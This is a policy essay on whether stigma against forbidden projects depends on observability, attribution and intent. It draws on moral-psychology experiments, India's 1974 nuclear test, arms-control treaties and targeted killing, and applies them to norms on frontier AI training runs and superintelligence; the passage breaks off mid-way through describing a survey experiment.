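Psychologists have measured how much ordinary people care about intent when they assign blame. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers who lose control on an icy road. In Massachusetts, the one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a child faces at least two and a half years in prison. The drivers were equally reckless, so the difference in punishment comes from the outcome.

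To separate state of mind from outcome, Cushman wrote short stories that varied whether a character believed an action would hurt someone, whether the character wanted to hurt them, and whether the action did hurt them. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal while her partner is holding it. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings, making 64 stories. Volunteers on a website each read eight stories and rated every character from 1 to 7. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, another how much blame the character deserved, and a third how much punishment. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

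| Factor | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character believed that harm would follow | 62 | 50 | 38 |
| Character wanted the harm | 21 | 13 | 30 |
| Harm occurred | 3 | 22 | 20 |

Judgments depended more on what a character expected to happen than on what the character wanted, so regretting an expected harm did little to soften them. The outcome hardly affected how wrong people thought an act was, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. People assigned a little blame even to characters who had neither expected nor wanted the harm they caused. Intent therefore increases blame but is not strictly necessary for it.

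Another experiment used a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. When the rival was unharmed, 19.5 percent of participants would have given the runner no prison time. When the rival died of an unrelated allergy to hazelnuts in the same salad, 34.5 percent would have given none. In a second sample, the figures were 16 and 45 percent. Cushman proposes that a death makes people look for whoever caused it, and that once they find another cause, some never consider what the runner was trying to do. He tested this with only one pair of stories. If the effect holds more widely, a government whose secret project failed might escape condemnation because a rival's project caused a disaster at the same time.

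Cushman did not ask about lasting disgrace, so it is unclear whether stigma would follow judgements of wrongness or of blame. If it follows wrongness, a forbidden project that harmed nobody would be nearly as disgraceful as one that ended badly. If it follows blame, people would partly excuse the harmless project.

### When disapproval comes first

People's opinion of a result also affects whether they call it intentional. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said that he had harmed the environment intentionally.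 The second version replaced "harm" with "help" and kept the chairman just as indifferent, and 77 percent of its readers said that he had not helped the environment intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and orders a squad up it. When the order moved the soldiers into enemy fire, 77 percent said the lieutenant did this intentionally, but when it moved them out of enemy fire, 70 percent said he did not. Across both experiments, people gave the character an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good.

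*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate that followed, divides the explanations into two groups. Some researchers think the result reveals something about our concept of intentional action, while others explain people's answers without referring to that concept. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, review related evidence that people infer from an outcome what the agent must have had in mind.

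Audiences that already consider an act harmful are more likely to believe that the violator intended it. This makes intent an odd condition for stigma, because judgments of intent depend partly on judgments of harm. Two governments that disagree about whether a company meant to endanger the public may actually disagree about how bad its project was.

People may also care less about intent when an act breaks a taboo. Young and Saxe (2011) note that people generally forgive a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his partner, but they found that intent made less difference to judgements of offences such as incest than to judgements of physical harm. Tannenwald thought the world might treat an inadvertent nuclear use as an aberration. If people react to nuclear weapons partly as they do to incest, the world might be less forgiving than she expected.

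### From Jenny to a government

The direction of these results probably carries over to states and companies, but the percentages do not. Cushman told his readers what each character believed and wanted, whereas governments have to infer a rival's beliefs from its conduct, usually with an opinion of the rival already formed. The percentages also depend on the design of the stories, in which half of the characters expected harm and half did not. If nearly all real violators know what they are doing, belief will explain little of the difference in how harshly people judge them, and outcomes or aims will explain more.

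The characters in these cases were all individuals, too. Knobe's chairman runs a company, but he is one man who hears the warning and answers it. In a real company the vice-president might never mention the environment, and then it is hard to say what "the company" believed. Thompson's answer is that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. That covers a chairman who arranged not to be told, but it is harder to apply to a firm in which fifty people each knew a part of the truth that was harmless on its own.

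Cushman and Young (2011) report that people judge harm used as a means to a greater good more severely than harm that is only a side effect. Most of the harm that companies do is a side effect of making money, so this should make people more lenient towards them, although Knobe's results suggest that people will still call the harm intentional.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device more than 100 metres underground. Two hours later the foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider. As Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Singh called it a peaceful nuclear explosion that would keep India abreast of uses such as mining and earth moving, and said that India remained wholly opposed to military uses. Outsiders therefore knew what had happened, who had done it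 and that it was deliberate, and could dispute only whether its purpose was peaceful.

Schneider replied that the United States did not believe it possible to tell peaceful explosions from military ones. He had a good technical case, since a device that can excavate a mine can also destroy a city. But both superpowers had their own programmes for peaceful nuclear explosions, and the American one had carried out 27 tests by 1973. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers offer such explosions to other countries and forbade its other members to make the devices. India had refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. It had joined the 1963 test ban, which permitted underground explosions.

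The plutonium, however, came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water, and India had agreed with both countries to use the reactor for peaceful purposes. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces the dispute over that phrase. In October 1970 the State Department warned India that a peaceful explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would violate their agreements. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India not to use Canadian plutonium for any kind of nuclear device. In February 1972 American analysts predicted that India would probably call an explosive "peaceful" and claim to have kept its word.

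The governments with the clearest grievances reacted quite differently to India's 1974 nuclear test. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, cabled Washington the day after the test that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction", which would antagonise India without affecting other countries' programmes much (Kissinger 1974). He ordered officials to respond only when asked, and in a low key. The Soviet Union had tried to dissuade India beforehand, but did not criticise it afterwards and supplied what Canada had withdrawn. Pakistan, India's neighbour and enemy, had an active weapons programme by the mid-1970s, according to American intelligence.

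Kissinger's reasons for the mild American response had nothing to do with doubt about India's purpose. His own department had rejected the distinction between "peaceful" and military nuclear explosions four years earlier. According to another National Security Archive collection, the "peaceful" label did not prevent censure, and India lost much of the foreign technical help on which its civilian nuclear programme had relied. The label may have given the Soviet Union, which wanted good relations with India, the reason it needed to stay silent, but that is only a guess.

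Krishnaswami (2007), in *What US thought of India's 1974 nuke test*, contrasts Kissinger's restrained response to that test with the sanctions Washington imposed when India tested again in 1998. By then India had dropped the peaceful label and declared itself a nuclear weapon state. The contrast is limited evidence that the declared aim matters, because Congress had also passed a law in 1994 requiring sanctions, and most countries had signed the 1996 test ban.

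India may have had no simple aim when it set off its nuclear explosion in 1974. On the day of the explosion, the US embassy attributed it to domestic gloom and a wish for other countries to take India seriously. If the embassy was right, mining was mostly a pretext, but accusing India of building bombs would also have been premature. That August, American intelligence agencies thought India would probably produce a few weapons in secret, yet the Indian government made no basic decision to do so until the 1980s. India had acquired the option of building bombs, but an intent to build them would have been hard to prove because its leaders had not yet settled the question.

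The exporters responded by making the purpose of an explosion irrelevant. In 1975 seven supplier states, including Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of those meetings. Their guidelines, published in 1978, told members to export listed items only if the buyer's government formally ruled out using them for any nuclear explosive device. A buyer who gave that assurance could no longer defend an explosion by saying it was for mining.

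### Banning a purpose and banning an act

The Chemical Weapons Convention could not ban possession of all toxic chemicals, because some, such as chlorine, have legitimate uses. It relies instead on the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose.

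This makes the ban very wide. A chemist cannot escape it by inventing a nerve agent that is on no list. States condemned the 2018 attempt to kill Sergei Skripal with a Novichok agent even though the convention's schedules, which list chemicals for inspection, did not yet include such agents.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause about types and quantities lets inspectors judge intent from physical evidence. A waterworks may hold a hundred tonnes of chlorine, but an army breaks the convention by loading a single cylinder into a bomb. Sarin has so few innocent uses that a large stock is nearly proof of hostile intent. The convention allows a state no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes. Intent is harder to judge with chlorine, because an army's stock may look like anyone else's until the army uses it as a weapon.

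The 1996 test-ban treaty instead prohibits any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped the demand in return for a chance to raise the matter again at a review conference. Under this treaty, India's explosion would have been a violation whether Singh was sincere or not.

The difference affects how much an accuser has to prove. Suppose observers are 90 percent sure that a tremor was a nuclear explosion and, if it was, 60 percent sure that its purpose was military (both figures are invented). Under a rule against any explosion, the probability of a violation is 90 percent. Under a rule against military explosions it is:

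0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

A government that wants to be 80 percent sure before it condemns anyone would act under a rule against all explosions but wait under a rule against only military ones. Better seismometers would hardly help, because they cannot record what an explosion was for. Even if they made the explosion certain, the probability that it was military would rise only to 60 percent.

In discussing the alleged Chinese test of June 2020, Rodgers and Bermudez list four reasons why China might have crossed the line. It could have been checking the safety of its warheads, improving their design, learning what another country's muffled test would look like, or making a mistake. All four could produce the same tremor. The first three would violate an act-based rule equally clearly, so only the mistake would be open to argument.

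### Safety tests that exploded

The United States has had several apparent mistakes of this kind. In most warheads, chemical explosive surrounds a plutonium core. When the explosive detonates at many points at once, it squeezes the core evenly until a chain reaction starts. A fire or a fall might set off the explosive at a single point. In the 1950s designers wanted to be sure that this would not cause a nuclear explosion, so they set off the explosive at one point on purpose. Between 1955 and 1958 they carried out 33 safety experiments, and only ten had no measurable nuclear yield.

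The largest yield came from Coulomb-C on 9 December 1957. According to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history of the Nevada test site, nobody expected a significant reaction, but the device exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT. Radiation on a nearby highway reached 50 roentgens an hour, and construction workers at another part of the site had to take cover. The cloud reached Los Angeles, where very low readings caused some public concern.

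But Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Projects 57, 58, and 58A* (1997), a reference page on the tests, describes Coulomb-C as a deliberate "overtest" meant to produce a nuclear yield, in order to find the upper limit of what was safe. The accounts may be compatible if the testers wanted a small yield and were surprised by a large one. Either way, it is unclear how far the best-known accident in the programme was an accident, even though the responsible government has acknowledged the test and written a history of it. A foreign government would have had much less chance of finding out what the testers intended.

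The size of an explosion is no guide to intent either. Franklin, a weapons test in the same year, was meant to explode properly but fizzled at 140 tons, less than a third of the yield of a safety experiment. Diablo failed to go off on the first attempt because of a power failure. The Diablo team clearly intended a nuclear explosion, but none took place that day, so the attempt would not have broken a rule against explosions. Cushman's readers, who hardly cared about outcomes when they judged wrongness, would probably have found the failed attempt about as wrong as a successful one.

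An act-based rule misses failed attempts and catches accidents. A government could reduce the second error by treating lack of intent as an excuse, rather than making intent part of the offence. An explosion would count as a violation once observers had established that it took place. The state responsible could then argue for leniency by opening its records and showing what its scientists had expected. That state can prove an accident much more easily than foreigners can disprove one, so if it refused to show anything, it would have to accept the worse interpretation.

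The excuse that a nuclear yield was unintended would also weaken with repetition. Before Pascal-A, a safety experiment in July 1957, the testers anticipated as much as 200 tons of yield and put the device at the bottom of a 500-foot shaft. They did not particularly want a nuclear explosion, but they could not have been surprised by one. After 23 measurable yields in 33 experiments, anyone who repeated them under a test ban would be taking a known risk and could at best plead recklessness.

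### When the act is enough

When a rule bans a sharply defined act that people seldom commit without realising it, a violation can be shown without proving intent. This works best when the act also has few valuable innocent uses. Nuclear explosions met that condition fairly well, since by 1996 nobody had made much money from peaceful ones and governments lost little by forbidding them. Chlorine does not meet it at all, because it has many valuable civilian uses.

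A ban on training runs above a fixed amount of compute would resemble the test ban, because a developer could not run 100,000 chips for a month by accident. The developer's commercial or strategic aims would not affect whether it had broken the limit, so the limit would also forbid an equally large run for designing medicines. A ban on superintelligence, defined by what a system can do, would be more like a ban on nuclear yield in a safety test. The developer might not know beforehand how capable the system would be, and the first time it could claim surprise with some plausibility.

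Showing that somebody broke a rule is still easier than disgracing them for it. Audiences care about what the violator believed, as the 62 percent in Cushman's table suggests, and a treaty can't make them stop. But an act-based rule can change which belief matters. Before Canada and the United States warned India that they would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, a critic had to argue that India wanted a bomb. After the warnings, a critic could argue that India knew its suppliers' position and went ahead, and Singh's own account of the morning doesn't contradict this.

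## Commercial or strategic purpose in frontier AI development

India could call its 1974 explosion peaceful because the same device can dig a mine or destroy a city. Most military technology has some civilian counterpart, and governments have still agreed to limit much of it. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to explain why some of these dual-use technologies allow agreements and others don't. They rate each technology on two scales:

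- Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is low when the two look alike, when engineers develop and deploy them in similar ways, and when an owner can quickly convert one into the other.
- Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

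Low distinguishability means states need more monitoring, since a forbidden weapons plant may look like a permitted factory. High integration makes states less willing to accept monitoring, since inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. An inspector at a drone factory may learn how the host makes its other aircraft, while one at a nuclear reactor learns little about the host's tanks.

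| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Rivals need little monitoring, and it exposes little (long-range missiles after 1970) | Monitoring would expose a lot, but rivals need little of it (warships, aircraft) |
| Low distinguishability | Rivals need a lot of monitoring, but states can tolerate it (nuclear materials) | Rivals need a lot of monitoring, and states refuse it (cyber weapons) |

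Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They coded 24 technologies as 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. Of the five cases in the dead zone, four produced no agreement and the fifth, biological weapons, produced a treaty without any means of verification. They count 23 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

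That record is weaker than it looks, because they graded the cases themselves. They count motor vehicles among the four failures but list no proposed limits on them. Anti-satellite weapons are better evidence. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans answered that they would never use it as a weapon, but could not find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would disclose too much about other American systems. Cold War hostility alone doesn't explain the failure, since the same two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979, when the satellite talks were already in trouble.

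### Missiles and biotechnology

Long-range missiles became easier to limit. When Washington proposed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in underground silos. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. The change in the rockets was not the only reason, since reconnaissance satellites had also improved, but a 1971 intelligence estimate did rely on the physical differences between space rockets and missiles.

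Biotechnology had few civilian uses until the 1950s. Genetic engineering changed that, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. A fermenter can make either vaccines or biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty in ways that other states found hard to detect. Biotechnology companies strongly opposed later attempts to add inspections, which failed.

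Chemical weapons complicate the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemicals the same ratings as biotechnology, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, and had few secrets worth stealing, while biotechnology companies had breakthroughs to protect. The explanation is plausible, but they reached it by studying how the negotiations went, and the ratings alone would not have predicted the inspections.

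### Where AI training falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They are extrapolating from 29 cases, all of which are weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. Still, applying their scales to training runs supports their expectation.

Military and civilian AI development are hard to distinguish on nearly every count. Training runs for both use the same chips, buildings and power, and developers follow the same steps until they refine the model for particular work. A government that obtains a model's parameters can convert the model to another use very quickly, because it can copy them without rebuilding anything. Deployment differs most, since a product has customers, unlike a secret weapon, but outsiders can observe that only after training ends.

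Integration is also high, though harder to rate. Only a few sites can train frontier models, as in the nuclear industry, and each run is expensive. But the models have thousands of uses, and the sites are rarely devoted to one of them. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on the lessons of 1963, Daley (2026) points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector sent only to measure a run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. In this respect AI developers are more like biotechnology companies, which have new secrets every month, than like the chemical industry of the 1990s.

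Daley places large clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because their power supply, cooling and chip supply are all visible. This is compatible with the dead zone, because an outsider has some chance of learning how much a developer could compute but almost none of learning why it is computing. A norm about the size of training runs would therefore be easier to monitor than a norm about their purpose.

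Stigma faces the same two problems as treaties. Low distinguishability makes an accusation hard to prove. High integration gives an innocent developer a good reason to keep inspectors out, so an audience can infer very little from its refusal.

### Two identical training runs

Suppose that two companies each train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips for 33 days, using the same code and the same data. Company A wants to sell the model as a research assistant. Company B has a secret agreement with its government, which will keep the model, use it to build more capable successors, and try to gain a monopoly of power before any rival can respond. An observer with complete logs of both runs would find no difference between them, and would have to look for signs elsewhere:

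| Sign | Why company B would show it | Why company A might show it too |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The government pays and expects no profit | Governments subsidise industry for jobs and growth, and investors tolerate years of losses |
| Security | Spies might copy or sabotage the model | Competitors might copy an expensive product |
| Priority access | Officials need the model before anyone else has it | Officials test models for danger before release |
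| Release plans | Release would give the advantage away | The company may think the model unsafe, or too costly to run |
| Government contracts | The defence ministry is the real customer | Ministries buy software from many companies |

Companies and officials have themselves offered innocent explanations for several of these signs. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that leading AI companies asked the Trump administration in March 2025 to bring advanced models into federal departments. They presented this as a way to stay ahead of China, and it would also have brought them customers. Priority access may soon become routine, since The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected Washington and Beijing to exchange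 methods for testing advanced models before release.

Funding is also an ambiguous sign. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that companies that must show growth to raise money have a reason to release products quickly, while those whose computing costs outrun their funds may postpone training. A publicly listed company would eventually have to explain to shareholders why it had spent heavily on a model it never sold. The absence of any release is therefore the most informative of the five signs, but it comes last, when company B's government may already have what it wanted.

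Several weak signs of a bid for power are stronger evidence if they are independent than if they share a cause. Suppose an observer initially gives a 5 percent chance that a run belongs to a bid for power, and each sign is one and a half times as likely in such a run as in a commercial one (both figures are invented). Five independent signs would raise the probability to 29 percent. But a single ordinary defence contract can bring government money, vetted staff, early access for officials and a delayed release. If all five signs come from one contract, they provide about as much evidence as one sign, and the probability rises only to 7 percent.

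The model's design would not be much evidence of its purpose either. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* argues that private developers don't consider possible military uses when they design a system. A military could therefore still acquire a model that has no military features. If Company A's government seized its model a week after training ended, the training run would have served a purpose that nobody at A had. A's directors might also want both profit and national supremacy and never have to choose between them, much as India's leaders in 1974 had a nuclear option but no settled plan.

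A leaked copy of company B's secret agreement would settle the question. But a government that had stolen a copy might keep it secret to protect its spy, and if the copy were released, B would call it a forgery.

The experiment also assumes that company A is innocent. That holds if the norm is only against attempts to gain lasting dominance, because A's purpose is commercial. But if the norm is against building superintelligence for any purpose, A is as guilty as B once its model is capable enough, and an observer doesn't need to know which company is which.

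### Superintelligence as a declared goal

Company B hides its aim, but real developers and governments often announce theirs:

- In January 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that the company was beginning to turn its aim beyond human-level AI to superintelligence.
- In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* opened with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The same month Mark Zuckerberg, who had just created Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version.
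- In September 2025 Eddie Wu announced Alibaba's roadmap toward artificial superintelligence.
- In November 2025 Microsoft formed a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence", which would remain under human control.
- In November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" and rejecting any global rules that would control or stifle it.

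Companies and presidents publicly state their goal in developing AI, which is a serious objection to the idea that AI escapes stigma because nobody can prove intent. If the audience thought the goal was wrong, these statements would be admissions of wrongdoing. Instead, companies make them to attract investors and staff, and presidents make them to impress other presidents.

Part of the answer is that the speakers mean different things by "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the order's definition, which covers whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence and could include a spam filter. Trump's boast in Shenzhen is therefore poor evidence that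 his government is trying to build AI far beyond human ability. Zuckerberg's personal assistants and Microsoft's controlled systems also fall short of a monopoly of power. The *AI Action Plan* comes closest to declaring a bid for dominance, but it refers to technology in general.

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" may damage a future norm more than it damages the evidence. Tannenwald saw putting nuclear weapons in a separate category as a first step towards the taboo. The order puts superintelligence in the same category as ordinary software, so anyone who wants to condemn it now has to explain which kind they mean. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which could in principle separate the two again.

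Beijing has been more reserved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it respected the switch and attached importance to it. But in November China's state news agency was still writing "AI", and it reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep the technology under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents this account alongside the American one. Poe Zhao notes that a Chinese safety framework lists self-improving models as a risk, though the framework is guidance, not law.

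Many people do disapprove. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and links the renaming to the technology's poor reputation. But much of that reputation comes from electricity prices and lost jobs, which are complaints about AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes a November 2026 essay in which Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted the essay with a call to ban the technology. Wang asked researchers to depart from the "default path", but he still works for a company whose goal is superintelligence.

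Governments mostly object to a rival's success. Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development also asked Washington to block chip sales to China, and Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. Each government might sincerely condemn the other's bid for superintelligence while approving of its own. Third countries have little reason to treat this ordinary rivalry as a norm.

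Better evidence of intent would add little condemnation while few governments object to attempts to build superintelligence. Suppose that 20 of 100 governments think any such attempt is wrong, and that the evidence convinces half of all governments that a certain project is one. If the two opinions are unrelated, 10 governments will condemn the project. Evidence that convinced every government would raise that to 20. If the evidence stayed the same but 80 governments thought such attempts were wrong, 40 would condemn it.

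### Banning undeclared runs

A rule could avoid the question of purpose. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. Failing to declare such a run or open it to monitoring would be a breach. The two governments would only have to prefer advance warning to surprise, and would not have to agree on whether superintelligence is desirable.

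Under this rule, company B could not use company A as cover. If B trained its model without declaring it, B would be in breach whatever its contracts said, and nobody would need a copy of the secret agreement to establish that. A would also be in breach if it failed to declare, which seems fair, since a company with a product to sell loses little by announcing that it is training one. Intent would still matter for runs slightly over the limit, because a developer might exceed it by miscounting, but that excuse would not be believable for a run ten times over.

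But company B could also declare its run and carry on. The rule forbids concealment, so a bid for dominance that follows the procedure would be lawful, and so would Alibaba's roadmap. Any stigma the rule created would attach to secrecy. At first the stigma might be weak, because an undeclared run sounds like missing paperwork. It could grow if every major developer declared its runs for several years, because a failure to declare would then stand out and people would ask what the developer was hiding.

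The limit would also weaken as developers learn to do more with less compute. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. He thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now but expects the agreement to need revision. Checking the declarations would also expose secrets, so the problem of integration remains even though the rule removes the need to distinguish one purpose from another.

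Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend regulating behaviour, through its observable effects, rather than capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. They accept that other states could then respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but responding afterwards would be useless against a successful bid for a monopoly of power. A duty to declare has the advantage of applying before a training run begins.

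Whoever is ahead is the hardest to persuade. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to join, because a warning would give the others time to react. Washington and Beijing have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but the leader gives up much less by doing that, since both sides want to contain an incident. A rival could tell from a declared training run when to expect the next advance, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that his government values its lead more than the reassurance such declarations would bring.

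## Whether stigma needs all three conditions, and when exposure weakens a norm

A duty to declare training runs would make concealment the offence, which assumes that disgrace depends on exposure. The claim that stigma strictly requires observability, attribution and intent is stronger, and a single act that carries stigma without all three would refute it. Biological weapons and torture both look like counterexamples.

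### Condemnation without witnesses

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about two decades. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outside experts argued about the cause until after Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992. Throughout those years most of the world regarded biological weapons as abhorrent, and the Soviet Union publicly supported the ban.

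An audience can condemn a kind of act even if it can't detect violations, but it has to catch a particular violator before it can condemn them. Biological weapons carried a stigma although nobody could check who had them, yet the Soviet Union escaped most of the disgrace for as long as it could dispute what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

People first learned to abhor biological weapons only partly from visible attacks, so those cases only partly support the three conditions. Biological attacks have been rare, and for decades few people outside China knew about the largest modern campaign, which Japan waged there during the Second World War. But everyone knew about epidemics, so even someone who has never heard of a germ attack can imagine spreading plague on purpose. A stigma can therefore form when people have seen the harm, even if hardly anyone has seen a violation. This is harder for superintelligence,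 because nobody has seen the harm or a violation.

Torture has the opposite history. Until the eighteenth century, courts in much of continental Europe used it openly as a lawful way to get confessions. Anyone could find out that it happened, who had ordered it and that they had done so deliberately, yet it disgraced hardly anybody. Today nearly every government condemns torture, and those that practise it usually hide it, partly because it is so stigmatized.

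Secrecy can therefore be a sign of stigma. In *Killing Norms Softly*, a study of American targeted killing, Banka and Quinn (2018) follow Vincent Keating in listing four options for a government that wants to break a norm. It can break the norm without explanation, redescribe its conduct so that it seems to comply, argue openly for changing the norm, or conceal what it is doing. Scholars usually take concealment as a sign that a government doesn't expect to win the argument in public. As with China's alleged nuclear test, this inference is only safe if the violator has no other reason to hide, and an AI company always has another reason, which is to keep its work from competitors.

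Stigma can also deter an act that is hard to observe when the act takes a long time. If a secret weapons programme had a 10 percent chance of exposure each year (an invented figure), its chance of exposure over ten years would be 65 percent, which a government that cares about its reputation would have to take seriously. A 33-day training run with the same annual risk would face only a 1 percent chance of exposure before it finished. Someone could still reveal it later, but by then the developer would have the model.

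### Visible acts that bring little disgrace

The three conditions are not sufficient either, as Hiroshima showed. Even an existing norm can break down when everyone can see the violations. In September 1939 Britain and Germany both agreed not to bomb civilians. By 1945 both had deliberately bombed cities, and neither could have hidden it. Each side's attacks gave the other a reason to continue. In *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, Gibbons and Lieber (2018) compare the norm against nuclear use with the norm against strategic bombing and conclude that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think.

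According to *Membership has its Privileges* (Keating, 2022), the United States has used targeted killing for two decades with very little criticism from most states. Some scholars fear that other states will copy the practice until the older norms against assassination collapse. Keating thinks this fear may be overstated. He bases this on the distinction between an international system, whose members merely deal with each other, and an international society, whose members also share rules. If he is right, other states can tolerate a powerful violator without abandoning the norm for everyone else.

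Banka and Quinn explain how the practice became acceptable inside the United States. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies led to a presidential order banning assassination. Until 2001 American governments acted as though the order tightly limited, and perhaps forbade, CIA operations to kill particular people. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration reinterpreted the ban. The press reported the new programme's first strike, in Yemen in 2002, almost immediately, but the programme remained officially secret for years. Robert Gibbs, President Obama's first press secretary, recalled being told not even to acknowledge that it existed.

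Banka and Quinn call this combination of official secrecy and public awareness "quasi-secrecy". It has four stages:

1. The government secretly changes its policy to permit what it used to forbid.
2. Journalists report the new practice, and the government refuses to confirm or deny it.
3. Officials leak favourable details while the practice stays officially secret.
4. If opposition remains weak, the government admits the practice and defends selected parts of it.

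The fourth stage came in 2012, when Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said plainly that the United States carried out targeted strikes. In 2016 the government released figures for strikes and civilian casualties, and the public hardly reacted. Banka and Quinn suggest that people had known about the strikes for so long that they assumed somebody had settled the legal questions years earlier. Official silence had also left critics without agreed facts or officials who had to answer them.

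Many Americans therefore knew that the killings were happening, that they were deliberate and who was responsible. But they never all learned this at the same moment, when each could expect the others to respond. By the time the government confirmed the killings, the practice had become routine. When an act is observable but not common knowledge, an audience can get used to it, even if it might have condemned the act had it learned of it all at once.

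This is a single case, and Banka and Quinn don't claim that quasi-secrecy always works or that either administration planned it as a whole. They assume that Americans came to accept targeted killing, and note that the United States found torture harder to legitimise, although secrecy played a part there too. One reason may be that photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared suddenly in 2004. But torture also carried an older and stronger stigma, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sudden exposure. If sudden exposure does matter, an AI developer could avoid much of the disgrace of a forbidden project by letting rumours circulate for a year or two before confirming them.

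### Whether people object to secrecy itself

An audience that tolerates an act might still punish the government for hiding it. Polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action. In a 2012 poll, more Americans supported military action than covert action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But people who reject covert action may simply expect it to fail or to involve ugly methods. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tried to separate these reasons in three experiments, each with about 1,000 American adults.

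Her participants read about two imaginary crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that might spread. In one story the government told the public about its intervention, and in the other it kept the intervention completely secret. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval). They then learned, at random, that the intervention had succeeded or failed, and rated the actions again.

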